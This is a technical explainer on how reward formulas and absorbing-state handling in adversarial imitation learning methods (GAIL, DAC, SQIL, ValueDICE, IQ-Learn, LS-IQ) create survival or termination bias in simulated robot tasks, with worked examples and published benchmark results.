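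In practice, penalties are finite because the discriminator's output lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the regularisation that stabilises training discourages extreme values. Programmers also often set a minimum for the number inside the logarithm. Jena and colleagues do this for the positive reward, computing −log(max(ε, 1 − D)) so that it never exceeds log(1/ε). Likewise, if D cannot fall below some small ε, the penalty for a single step under the negative reward cannot exceed log(1/ε).

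Walking is not free either. A learner that matches the expert perfectly has D = 1/2 and pays log 2 on every step. With little discounting, N steps of good walking cost about N·log 2, so falling immediately gives the higher return when

N > log(1/ε) / log 2

For ε = 0.01 the fall costs 4.61. Six steps of perfect imitation cost 4.16 and seven cost 4.85, so quitting wins from N = 7. A smaller floor helps surprisingly little:

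| Lowest possible D | Cost of the fall | Quitting wins from (no discounting) | Quitting wins from (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 10 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 20 steps | 23 steps |

The penalty for a one-step fall would exceed the penalty for 1,000 steps of perfect walking (a discounted total of 69.3 at γ = 0.99) only if D dropped to about 10⁻³⁰.

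The calculation assumes that the learner already walks perfectly. Early in training it walks badly, so continuing brings a larger penalty. If D is 0.1 on its ordinary steps, the penalty is 2.30 per step, and with ε = 0.01 quitting gives a higher return from the third step. The incentive to quit is therefore strongest before the learner has had a chance to improve. Wang similarly argues that a survival task requires a good deal of exploration at the start, and that a penalty on every step discourages the learner from staying in the good states long enough to explore.

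Even a perfect classifier deters the learner only from endings that never appear in the expert's data. Suppose one in a thousand of the expert's recorded steps is a particular kind of fall. If the learner falls in exactly that way on the first step of every episode, the optimal D for the fall is 1/1001 and the penalty is 6.9, a tenth of the total penalty for walking 1,000 steps perfectly.

Survival bias is harder to remove than termination bias because it persists even with a perfect classifier, as the three-state example shows. Termination bias depends more on how confident the discriminator's predictions can get, and therefore on details such as clipping and regularisation that seem unrelated to episode length.

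### When each bias helps and when it harms

Across the different kinds of task, the two formulas compare as follows:

| What an early end means | Positive reward | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, such as a fall | helps | harms |
| Success, such as reaching a goal | harms | helps |
| Either success or failure | discourages both | favours whichever is quicker |
| Episodes cannot end early | no bias | no bias |

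Wang tested the first and last rows with GAIL, using five expert recordings per task. Scores are normalised so that 1 is roughly expert level:

| Task | Can a fall end the episode? | Positive reward | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.10 |
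| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The two formulas perform almost equally where the learner cannot end an episode, but the negative reward fails completely where it can. The failure cannot be explained by log D simply being a poor training signal, since it was good enough for HalfCheetah and Reacher.

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less common than people had thought, and termination bias much more common. But the choice of tasks explains the results at least as well. Finishing quickly is not the main way to succeed in any of the six tasks, so a positive reward could do little harm.

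A reward that encourages survival can do harm even in survival tasks. In the same experiments and on the same scale, the reward e^D, which is always at least 1, scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and −0.01 on Ant. Using D itself as the reward, which is also never negative, gave expert-level results on all three. The two rewards differ in how much a learner receives for staying alive without imitating the expert. When D is near 0, e^D gives about 1 per step, about 61% of the 1.65 that a perfect imitator gets at D = 1/2, while D itself and −log(1 − D) give almost nothing. Wang suspects that the high minimum does its damage early in training, when even very unconvincing behaviour receives at least 1.

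In the second row of the table, a designer would often choose a negative reward anyway. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, gave their ordinary reinforcement-learning baselines a reward of −1 per step on several robot-manipulation tasks to make the robot finish as fast as possible. This is safe as long as the learner can end the episode only by succeeding. If it can also end the episode by breaking something, both −1 per step and log D give it an incentive to do so.

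### Survival bonuses that designers add on purpose

People who write rewards by hand have long known about the incentive to end episodes early, and the usual remedy is to add a positive constant to the reward at every step. Grandia, Knoop and colleagues (2025) did this in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character*, for a small two-legged robot built at Disney to perform for audiences. The robot learned in simulation to reproduce movements drawn by animators. Its reward compared its pose directly with the target pose and used no discriminator. An episode ended if the head or torso touched the ground, or if they hit each other.

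Grandia and colleagues give their robot a survival reward of 20 per step to stop it "seeking early termination of the episode at the beginning of training". It might do so because the penalties can outweigh the other rewards. The robot can get at most 7 per step for tracking the body's position, orientation and speed and placing both feet correctly, while the penalties have no limit. A single neck joint that is 15 degrees out of place subtracts about 7, which cancels the reward for doing everything else perfectly. An untrained robot gets nearly everything wrong, so without the survival reward its best option would often be to fall over and end the episode. With it, the same joint has to be about 30 degrees out before the total drops below zero.

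*HuMBLE* (2026), which trains legged robots on recordings of human movement, includes a similar constant to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward positive. *SALSA-RL* (2025) uses one to make the spacecraft in Lunar Lander hover, which is the behaviour that Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues were trying to eliminate. It removes the bonuses for landing, adds a penalty of 300 for touching the ground, and gives a reward of 0.2 for every step in the air.

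Some designers add such a bonus to a learned reward as well. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) trains simulated drivers with AIRL's logit reward and adds an adjustable constant to it. Without the constant, a strong discriminator makes the average reward negative, which weakens the drivers' incentive to avoid the events that end an episode, namely collisions and leaving the road. Kostrikov and colleagues had described the same effect at the start of AIRL training, when the learner is easy to tell from the expert.

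## How discriminator-actor-critic learns what the end of an episode is worth

A designer who adds a constant by hand has to know in advance whether the task requires long or short episodes. Discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), which Kostrikov and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019, is designed to learn this from the expert's recordings. It keeps GAIL's basic loop but drops the assumption that everything after termination is worth zero. The discriminator scores the end of an episode like any other step, and the learner receives the corresponding reward.

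### Wrapping an episode

The correction starts with a change to the data, usually called wrapping. For every episode that terminated, the program does three things:

1. It redirects the last transition, so that the final live step leads to the absorbing state s_a instead of to whatever observation the simulator returned.
2. It appends one more transition, from s_a to s_a.
3. It adds an indicator feature to every observation, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. All the other features of the absorbing state are zero.

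The self-loop also needs an action because the discriminator takes state-action pairs. Orsini and colleagues use a zero action in their version. Without the indicator, an all-zero observation might be mistaken for a real one, such as that of a robot standing at the origin with every joint at rest.

Both the expert's recordings and the learner's episodes have to go through this procedure. If only the expert's recordings did, the absorbing state would appear only in the expert's data, and D would climb towards 1 there. At D = 0.99 the logit reward is 4.6 per step for ever, so the learner would try to end the episode however it could. Applying the procedure only to the learner's data would produce an equally large penalty for ending, even where the expert always finished.

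Wang notes that the method is inconvenient in practice because it turns a finite task into an endless one and requires someone to write wrappers that add the extra state to each environment.

### An endless reward from one recorded step

With wrapped data, the return from the last live step T onwards is

R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + γ r(s_a) + γ² r(s_a) + … = r(s_T,a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ)

where r(s_a) is the reward that the discriminator's score gives the absorbing state. The standard convention is the special case r(s_a) = 0.

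The infinite tail comes from the critic, the network that estimates values (the actor is the policy). In ordinary code, the target for a terminating step is just its reward. After wrapping, no transition in the data terminates, so the factor (1 − terminated) drops out and every target has the form r + γV(next state). For the self-loop, this means

V(s_a) = r(s_a) + γ V(s_a)

which has the solution r(s_a)/(1 − γ). A single recorded self-loop is enough, because the critic can use it again and again. The value takes a while to build up, though. If V(s_a) starts at zero and each update is exact, then at γ = 0.99 it takes 69 updates to reach half its final value and 230 to reach 90%.

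Putting the closed form γr(s_a)/(1 − γ) directly into the target for the last live step would avoid waiting for the critic to learn this value. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable. They don't explain why, but the large multiplier γ/(1 − γ) may be the reason. At γ = 0.99 it is 99, so a change of 0.1 in the discriminator's logit immediately moves the target by 9.9. The discriminator changes throughout training, and a critic that updates its estimate gradually averages out some of that movement.

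### Why the constant stops mattering

Counting the absorbing state restores the conservation law behind Ho and Ermon's proof: every policy again has a total occupancy of 1/(1 − γ), however soon its episodes end. The return is now

R(π) = r̄(π)/(1 − γ)

where the average r̄ includes the steps after termination. Adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return and leaves the ranking as it was. A policy with a lower average can no longer win by being longer or shorter, which is how both biases arose.

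With an optimal discriminator, exact imitation still gives the highest average reward under all three formulas. The return is now a fixed multiple of that average, so exact imitation also gives the highest return, provided that the discriminator's training data represent the full occupancies, including the absorbing state.

When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the positive reward is log 2 at every live step and in the absorbing state. The absorbing state's rewards continue forever, and their discounted sum is the 69.3 that GAIL's formula left out at termination. In the three-state task, a detour raised a perfect imitator's return from 1.38 to 2.05 under GAIL's formula. With the absorbing state's rewards included, the same detour lowers the return from 69.3 to 68.6.

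Without the correction, a learner does better to end the episode when it expects a negative average reward from continuing, and to continue when it expects a positive one. The correction changes this threshold from zero to r(s_a), the absorbing state's reward. The choice then depends only on the gap between r(s_a) and the rewards in non-absorbing states, which depends on the expert's data.

### An expert who stops after 10 steps and a learner who stops after 50

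Suppose that the expert completes a task in 10 live steps and the learner takes 50, with the same mixture of live behaviour. After wrapping, the expert's episode has 11 samples and the learner's has 51, with one absorbing sample in each. Orsini and colleagues train on equal numbers of expert and learner transitions and draw the learner's uniformly from everything stored. If the expert's are drawn uniformly too, the absorbing state makes up 1/11 of one half of the batch and 1/51 of the other. The optimal discriminator then gives it

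D = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/51) ≈ 0.82

and the logit reward is log(51/11) ≈ 1.53. Received for ever at γ = 0.99, this is worth about 153 from the moment of entry. Before the correction, that moment was worth nothing.

The theory, however, requires discounted occupancies, in which the absorbing state stands for all the steps after termination. Its share is γ¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 for the expert and γ⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 for the learner. The logit reward is the log of the ratio of these shares, 40 × log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.40. Summed with discounting over all the steps after termination, this reward is worth about 40, or roughly one unit for each of the learner's 40 surplus steps.

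The same expert and the same learner therefore give an absorbing state worth 153 or 40, depending only on how the program samples. But the live rewards change as well, because more absorbing samples mean a smaller share for everything else. The last column below gives the advantage in return of ending after 10 steps instead of 50, with the discriminator held fixed:

| Reward and sampling | Absorbing reward | Live reward | Advantage of ending at 10 |
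|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, no correction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, one self-loop per episode | 1.53 | −0.08 | 48.2 |
| Logit, discounted padding | 0.40 | −1.42 | 54.5 |
| Positive, no correction | 0 | 0.69 | −20.8 |
| Positive, one self-loop per episode | 1.73 | 0.66 | 32.1 |
| Positive, discounted padding | 0.91 | 0.22 | 20.9 |

The correction reverses the preference for episode length under the positive reward and creates one under the logit reward, where there had been none. In this example, the total incentive under the logit reward is about the same for both kinds of sampling, despite the difference between 153 and 40. Under the positive reward, the totals differ by about half.

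For longer episodes, the logit reward also becomes sensitive to when the episode ends. Suppose the expert's episodes end after 500 steps and the learner's after 50. By stopping at 50 instead of 500, the learner loses 138 when each episode has one self-loop and 326 with discounted padding. Both penalties correctly discourage stopping early, but the first is less than half as large as the second.

### How sampling changes the strength of the correction

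Adding more self-loops makes little difference to the logit reward. With ten per episode instead of one, the absorbing reward in the first example drops from 1.53 to 1.10 and the live reward from −0.08 to −0.51. The gap remains log 5, or 1.61, because both sides of the comparison gained the same number of copies. Both rewards drop by the same constant, which no longer affects which policy is best.

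Thinning the demonstrations is more dangerous. Kostrikov and colleagues follow Ho and Ermon in keeping only every twentieth step of the expert's recordings in their standard benchmarks, to make the task harder. If an expert's episodes terminate after 500 steps, and a programmer thins them to 25 steps before adding the self-loop, the absorbing state makes up 1/26 of the expert's data. It makes up only 1/501 of the data from a learner that matches the expert exactly, because the learner's episodes aren't thinned. The absorbing reward is then log(501/26) ≈ 2.96 when it should be zero, so a perfect imitator would gain by ending its episodes sooner. The gap between the absorbing reward and the reward for ordinary steps is off by log 20, whatever the length of the episodes.

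(An expert that always reaches the time limit has no self-loops for thinning to distort.)

The learner's side of the batch can go wrong in a similar way. DAC stores all the learner's past experience in a replay buffer and trains the discriminator on samples from it. Suppose that a learner ran into a 200-step time limit in its first 100 episodes and then finished in 10 steps, like the expert, in the next 100. The absorbing reward for the current policy should be zero. But the buffer holds 21,000 live steps and only 100 self-loops, and the optimal discriminator for that mixture gives an absorbing reward of about 2.95. The learner still has an incentive to finish sooner, even though it already finishes as quickly as the expert. This incentive fades slowly because each short episode adds few samples to the buffer. After about 1,800 short episodes, when they make up half the buffer, the absorbing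 reward is still 0.69.

### An expert that never falls

In many locomotion tasks the expert's recordings contain no terminations, because a good walker stays up until the time limit. The absorbing state appears only in the learner's data, so the optimal D for it is zero. Regularisation and numerical floors keep the actual output slightly above zero.

Suppose that D settles at 0.01 in the absorbing state. Under the negative reward, the learner then receives a penalty of 4.61 on every step after a fall, for a discounted total of 461, compared with 69.3 for walking perfectly forever. Without the correction, it received the 4.61 only once, which was less than the penalty for seven steps of perfect walking. The floor on D now hardly matters, because staying up gives a higher return as long as D is lower in the absorbing state than on the steps the learner would otherwise take.

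That condition can fail early in training. If the discriminator distinguishes the learner's data from the expert's so easily that every live step by the learner also scores 0.01, falling and carrying on earn the same return, so the learner has no incentive to prefer either. The correction removes the incentive to quit in this case, but the learner has an incentive to stay up only once some of its live steps look more like the expert's.

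Under the positive reward, the correction changes almost nothing here, because at D = 0.01 the absorbing reward is 0.01, close to the zero used under the old convention. The survival bonus remains, and it happens to favor this expert's behavior.

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes what goes wrong without wrapping. Suppose the expert takes an action in some state and the time limit then stops the episode, while the learner takes the same action in the same state and falls. A discriminator that receives only the state and the action cannot distinguish the two endings, so the learner appears to have imitated the expert perfectly. Wrapping records this difference in the data, because only the fall leads to the absorbing state.

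### Why a time limit must not lead to the absorbing state

This works only if the program doesn't add absorbing states to truncated episodes. The listing in Kostrikov and colleagues checks that the last state is terminal before adding one.

Suppose a programmer drops the test and wraps an expert who walks for 1,000 steps until time runs out. Absorbing samples then make up 1/1001 of the expert's data. A learner that falls after 50 steps gets an absorbing logit reward of log(51/1001) ≈ −2.98, which still discourages falling. But the reward is only −0.69 if it falls after 500 steps, and zero if it falls on the last step. The penalty for falling therefore shrinks as the learner improves, even though the expert never fell.

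The mistake also damages the critic. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) studies it for ordinary rewards and distinguishes two aims. If the learner should do as well as possible within a fixed period, the limit is part of the task, and the observation has to include the remaining time. If the learner should behave well indefinitely and the limit only serves to restart the simulator, the usual rule for truncation applies. A program that breaks this rule gives the same state different targets depending on whether time runs out there, and the critic learns an average of the two.

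In their experiments with Hopper, a robot that received the remaining time as part of its input learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, since falling then lost it no future reward. When the limit was not treated as the end of the episode, the robot learned from episodes of at most 300 steps to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. An agent imitating a steady walker needs to treat the limit in this second way, because the recordings stop at an arbitrary time limit.

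Handling time limits correctly also matters for DAC because it trains from a replay buffer. Pardo and colleagues argue that badly handled time limits are incompatible with stored experience, because where a learner runs out of time changes as its behaviour changes, so old transitions give outdated information about where episodes end. They repeated an earlier grid-world experiment in which larger buffers made learning much worse. When they included the next state's value at the time limit, buffer size had almost no effect.

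It can be hard to tell termination from truncation in older recordings. Before Gymnasium separated the two signals, its interface reported truncation only through an optional entry called TimeLimit.truncated. A data set that stored the "done" signal without that entry doesn't show which episodes to wrap.

A different mismatch appears in the human demonstrations that Orsini and colleagues used for two robot-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. The person could stop recording when they judged the task finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted exactly 200 steps. Wrapping cannot help with this mismatch because, although the discriminator might learn that the expert stops, the learner has no action that leads to the absorbing state, whatever its reward.

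### Reaching and pushing blocks

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on two tasks that an expert finishes quickly, where the positive reward should do the most harm. In the block-reaching task, Kuka-Reach, the input specifies which of the three blocks to touch. In Kuka-PushNext, the same simulated arm has to push one block along the table until it is next to another. The learner moves the gripper in three-dimensional space and observes the positions and orientations of the gripper and the blocks.

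A person wearing a virtual-reality headset provided the demonstrations by steering the gripper with a hand-held controller. Such recordings are noisy, and a person may do the same thing in several ways or may not do it very well. The learner received 600 demonstrations without subsampling, and the evaluation measured only whether it completed the task.

With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the person from the same demonstrations. The failure was not due to a shortage of data, since there were 600 full recordings and papers in this literature commonly use four thinned ones.

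The comparison leaves some doubt about how much the absorbing state contributed by itself. The paper presents it as a test of absorbing-state handling, but the algorithm's listing uses the logit reward, while the failed learner used the positive one. If the DAC runs followed the listing, both the reward and the absorbing-state handling changed. The logit reward has no built-in survival bonus and might have done better on these tasks even without the correction. In the Lunar Lander experiment, adding the learned absorbing reward sharply raised GAIL's score. That result is better evidence of the absorbing state's effect, because the rest of the method was meant to stay the same.

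### AIRL with and without the correction

The logit reward can also encourage the agent to cut episodes short, since it is mostly negative early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore ran AIRL's discriminator inside DAC with and without learned rewards for the absorbing state. They argue from the comparison that even a reward that can be positive or negative needs this correction. They report that without it, AIRL learns suboptimal policies and trains unstably on tasks with a survival bonus.

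This design is cleaner than the Kuka experiment because only the treatment of the ending differs. However, it does not quite test AIRL as Fu and colleagues published it. The original discriminator includes the probability that the policy gives to each action, but DAC trains its policy with TD3, whose policy picks a single action in each state and so provides no such probability. Orsini and colleagues could apply that part of AIRL only to the algorithms with stochastic policies.

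Their own study, published two years after the DAC paper appeared at ICLR, is the largest test of the correction. When the absorbing state was off, the positive reward did much better than the other formulas on the five tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour. Turning it on removed that advantage. They call an explicit absorbing state crucial wherever episodes vary in length. Each comparison covers many combinations of settings and four reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the result does not depend on one implementation.

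Adding an absorbing state doesn't make the reward formulas interchangeable. When they used one, Orsini and colleagues found that the logit reward performed best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* also used absorbing states in every experiment, but found that the positive reward performed much better. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, the only one of its tasks where the learner could not end an episode early, which suggests that termination still contributed to the difference.

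One possible explanation is the size of the absorbing reward. For a walker that never falls, the positive reward gives the absorbing state a value near zero, while the logit reward gives it a value hundreds of units below zero. Both rewards make staying up the better policy, but with the logit reward the critic has to estimate a much steeper drop in value, and small discriminator errors change that drop a lot. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

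In an early replication attempt, *Submission for issue #63*, vluzko (2019) reimplemented DAC from its pseudocode for a reproducibility challenge and matched the published performance on two of four simulated robots. The attempt used only one random seed, so it is weak evidence against the method. According to the reviewers, vluzko also found a sign error in the conference submission and speculated that a change in how the code handled terminal states might explain some of the remaining differences. One reviewer objected that this question had to be settled before publication, because absorbing states were a key feature of the original.

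Anyone working from the paper could still get the signs wrong. As printed, the loss in Kostrikov and colleagues' listing moves the discriminator D in the same direction on expert and learner data, so it could not train D to separate them.

### The tenfold saving comes from somewhere else

DAC is also known for needing far less experience than GAIL, but this comes from a separate change. GAIL is on-policy, so after each update it discards its old episodes and collects new ones with the current policy. It can learn from as few as 200 recorded expert steps, but may need up to 25 million steps of its own in the simulator. Using PPO, a different on-policy algorithm, reduces this to about 10 million in one comparison that Kostrikov and colleagues report.

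DAC is off-policy. It keeps old transitions in the replay buffer and reuses each one many times to train both the policy and the discriminator. Stored rewards would soon be out of date, so DAC recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator whenever it draws a transition.

Strictly, the discriminator should then weight each old transition by how much more or less often the current policy would produce it. Kostrikov and colleagues leave the weights out because the probabilities are hard to estimate and the weights could make training erratic, and they report that the method works well without them. Without the weights, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies. This mixture also distorts the absorbing reward after a sudden change in episode length.

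DAC reduced the number of environment interactions needed by an average factor of ten. On the standard simulated robots, with four demonstrations each, it outperformed GAIL in every environment within the first million steps. HalfCheetah most clearly separates the effect of adding absorbing states from that of reusing experience. Its episodes end only at the time limit, so the program never adds absorbing states to them, and any gain there must come from reusing experience.

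## Absorbing states in methods that learn a value function directly

Several imitation methods train only a value function, without DAC's discriminator, partly because training a discriminator against a policy is often unstable. These methods have no reward formula to choose, but they can still have survival or termination bias because a value function needs a value for the end of an episode, and some of them set it to zero.

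### Recovering a reward from a value function

The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the return a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take in s. If s′ is the next state, the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Moving the last term to the other side gives the inverse Bellman operator, which recovers a reward from a value function:

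r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. A program can therefore train only the Q-function, which implicitly defines the reward.

The proof assumes an endless process, so the programmer has to choose V(s′) when a step ends the episode. Suppose a robot falls and training pushes the implicit reward for that step towards −2. If the absorbing state has value zero, Q for the fall settles at −2. If the absorbing state also gives a reward of −2 at every step forever, its value is −200 at γ = 0.99, and Q settles at −200. The implicit reward for the fall is the same in both cases, but the learner chooses actions by comparing Q-values, so it will fall far more readily in the first.

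### One point for the expert, none for the learner

Soft Q imitation learning (*SQIL*; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives the expert's transitions a reward of 1 and the learner's own transitions a reward of 0. It trains a Q-function on equal numbers of each.

In SQIL, a state-action pair that occurs in both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience has two targets, 1 + γV(s′) and 0 + γV(s′). Squared-error training fits their average, weighted by how often the pair occurs in each set. The effective reward is therefore ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is the output D of an optimal discriminator, although SQIL never trains one.

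SQIL has a survival bias because D is never negative and the method assigns termination a value of zero. A perfect imitator earns 1/2 per live step. In the three-state task, going straight to the goal gives a return of 0.99, while making one detour first gives 1.48, even though the backward move earns nothing.

The values learned from the demonstrations show the same problem, because they fall as the expert gets closer to finishing. If we ignore the learner's data, a demonstrated step with k live steps left, including itself, has a value of (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 63.4 with 100 steps left, 9.6 with ten and 1 on the last step.

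Like other "soft" methods, SQIL also rewards the learner for keeping its choice of action random. With four actions, as in Lunar Lander, this bonus can reach log 4, or 1.39 per step, which is more than the reward for matching the expert. The bonus stops when the episode terminates.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the implicit zero but argue that SQIL is not sensitive to it, because their tasks include some where ending the episode is bad and others where success requires ending it. In Lunar Lander, SQIL landed successfully in 88% of episodes, against 89% for the expert. This shows that SQIL can succeed despite the zero, but they never ran it with another value, so they haven't shown that the zero makes no difference. They also measured success over the best 100 consecutive episodes during training, which would hide later periods of hovering.

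The zero value at termination also complicates the SQIL paper's comparison with GAIL. The paper corrected GAIL by learning a reward for the absorbing state, on the grounds that the uncorrected version has an unfair advantage, but it left SQIL's own survival bonus in place. This matters in the arcade games Breakout and Space Invaders, where losing a life counted as termination and staying alive is most of the task. SQIL beat the corrected GAIL on both games, but the uncorrected GAIL, with its positive reward, beat SQIL on Breakout and roughly equalled it on Space Invaders.

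In Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues ran uncorrected GAIL with the negative reward, which favours ending episodes quickly. When the lander started from a position that the demonstrations never covered, uncorrected GAIL succeeded in 98% of episodes, against 89% for SQIL and 67% for corrected GAIL. They conclude that uncorrected GAIL was "accidentally biased in the right way" in both settings.

### The constant that ValueDICE leaves open

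Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, introduced ValueDICE, which minimises the reverse KL divergence without needing fresh samples from the current policy. It starts from this identity, with both occupancies scaled to sum to one:

−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = min over x of { log E_E[e^x] − E_π[x] }

Here x is a cost, so the learner's reward is −x. The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E) + C for any constant C, because adding C to x raises both terms by the same amount. The derivation drops C on the assumption that episodes never terminate, in which case C cannot change the best policy.

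ValueDICE then replaces x with W(s,a) − γE[W(s′,a′)], where W is a value function for costs. This is the inverse Bellman operator again. Most of the second term cancels, leaving (1 − γ) times the average of W at the start of an episode. The program can estimate this average without running the current policy for whole episodes.

Suppose a programmer applied this objective to a task in which the learner's episodes last T steps, and set W to zero after termination. Adding C to the cost of every live step would still add C to the first term but only (1 − γ^T)C to the second, so the objective would change by γ^T·C. Since training minimises over x, it could lower the objective without limit by making C more and more negative, which rewards the learner more and more for each step it survives. For 10-step episodes γ^T is 0.90, so the effect is strong. For 1,000-step episodes it is 0.00004, so a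 programmer who tested only on long episodes might never notice.

### IQ-Learn's zero

Garg and colleagues' method, IQ-Learn, raises the implicit reward on the expert's data and lowers it on the learner's. A penalty on the squared reward keeps the gap between the two from growing without limit. The policy comes directly from Q and gives higher-valued actions a higher probability.

The published derivation covers only endless episodes. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, report that IQ-Learn deals with termination by changing the operator to

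r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (1 − ν) · γ · E[V(s′)]

where ν is 1 if the next state is terminal and 0 otherwise. This is the factor (1 − terminated) from ordinary reinforcement-learning code, and it has the same meaning: the absorbing state is worth zero. On the last step of an episode, the implicit reward is just Q.

The effect is easiest to see after rewriting the objective as LS-IQ does. In practice, IQ-Learn applies its penalty to both the expert's and the learner's data. With equal weights, a penalty strength c, and the bonus for randomness left out, it maximises

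E_E[r] − E_π[r] − (c/2) · (E_E[r²] + E_π[r²])

Completing the squares turns this into

1/c − (c/2) · (E_E[(r − 1/c)²] + E_π[(r + 1/c)²])

So maximising the objective is the same as regressing the implicit reward towards fixed targets, r_max = 1/c on the expert's data and r_min = −1/c on the learner's. With c = 0.5, the targets are 2 and −2. For a pair that occurs in both sets, the best-fitting reward is (2D − 1)/c, which is SQIL's effective reward, rescaled and shifted to be zero when the learner matches the expert perfectly.

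### Giving the absorbing state its full value

Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that the absorbing state should have the same reward targets as any other state. If it earns r_A on every step, its value is r_A/(1 − γ), and the operator becomes

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[(1 − ν)V(s′) + ν · r_A/(1 − γ)]

r_A equals r_max when the transition comes from the expert's data and r_min when it comes from the learner's. On the expert's last step, the target for Q is then r_max + γr_max/(1 − γ), which simplifies to r_max/(1 − γ). With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the target is 200 on the expert's last step and −200 on the learner's.

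The table compares these targets with the value of continuing forever. It leaves out the bonus for randomness and assumes no pair occurs in both sets.

| Method | Expert data, last step | Expert data, never ending | Learner data, last step | Learner data, never ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| IQ-Learn's operator, targets ±2 | 2 | 200 | −2 | −200 |
| LS-IQ's operator, targets ±2 | 200 | 200 | −200 | −200 |

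IQ-Learn's operator can produce both biases. If the learner behaves nothing like the expert, it receives a penalty of 2 for ending the episode and up to 200 for continuing, so it has a strong incentive to end the episode. If its behaviour is typical of the expert, it receives a reward of 2 for ending and up to 200 for continuing, so it has an incentive to delay the ending. LS-IQ's operator removes the difference between ending and continuing in both cases.

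When the expert and the learner end an episode with the same move, the target is again an average. If the expert finishes in 10 steps and the learner makes the same final move after 50, the move is a tenth of the expert's live steps and a fiftieth of the learner's, so D is 5/6. The move's Q-value settles at about 133 with LS-IQ's operator and at 1.33 with IQ-Learn's. Both are positive, as they should be for a learner that is too slow, but the second is so small that a few ordinary steps could outweigh it.

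DAC learns a single reward for the absorbing state, however the episode ended. In LS-IQ, the absorbing state's value depends on whether the ending came from the expert's or the learner's data, so a kind of fall that only the learner experiences gets the full −200 even if the expert's episodes also terminate.

### Computing the value or learning it

A program can set the absorbing state's value to r_A/(1 − γ) directly, as LS-IQ does, or let the critic learn the same value from a self-loop, as DAC does. Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that, for a given r_A, repeated updates with the inserted value converge to the same Q-function as the standard updates. This holds because both updates leave the true Q-function unchanged, and each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

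The two approaches can still behave differently during training. Direct insertion made DAC less stable, probably because it magnifies every change in the discriminator. LS-IQ can use direct insertion because its r_A is constant, so the inserted value does not change.

Constant rewards also bound Q. With reward targets of ±2, Q must lie between −200 and 200, and LS-IQ clips its Q targets to that range. For the expert's data, it instead replaces every Q target with the maximum, r_max/(1 − γ). Every demonstrated step then has a value of 200, even just before the end, which removes the decline in value that SQIL produces. Al-Hafez and colleagues admit that this replacement is only intuitively justified and biases the method towards the expert's data, but it improved performance significantly.

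### Falling humanoids

Al-Hafez and colleagues first compared the two operators on a toy task in which a point has to reach a green area and the episode terminates if the point enters a red one. The expert always takes the shortest path and never touches the red area. The learner solved the task with the new operator but did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's operator, because the penalty for entering the red area was too small.

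Their most informative experiment used Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They trained LS-IQ with and without the new treatment of absorbing states, keeping the clipping both times and leaving out the fixed targets for expert data. With the treatment, the average Q-value of steps that ended in a fall went to −200, and the robot learned to walk. Without it, that average stayed between −2 and −6, and some training runs failed. The failed runs show termination bias directly. The average Q-value of their ordinary steps was close to or below the value of falling, so the learned values favored staying upright only slightly or not at all.

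The wider comparison with IQ-Learn is harder to interpret. It covered Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and a simulated Atlas robot, with between 1 and 25 expert recordings in the main experiments. LS-IQ matched or beat every other method. One version of IQ-Learn did badly on Atlas, Walker2d and Hopper, where falls often end episodes, and Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect reward bias. But they chose Humanoid for the separate test partly because Walker2d and Hopper were too easy to show the effect of the absorbing-state treatment. If those two tasks are too easy to show it, reward bias can hardly be the only reason IQ-Learn did badly on them. LS-IQ's clipping and fixed targets probably account for some of the difference.

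IQ-Learn's own results also show that the zero need not be disastrous. With a single demonstration, Garg and colleagues report these scores:

| Task | DAC | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Walker | 4,108 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 1,438 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 381 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

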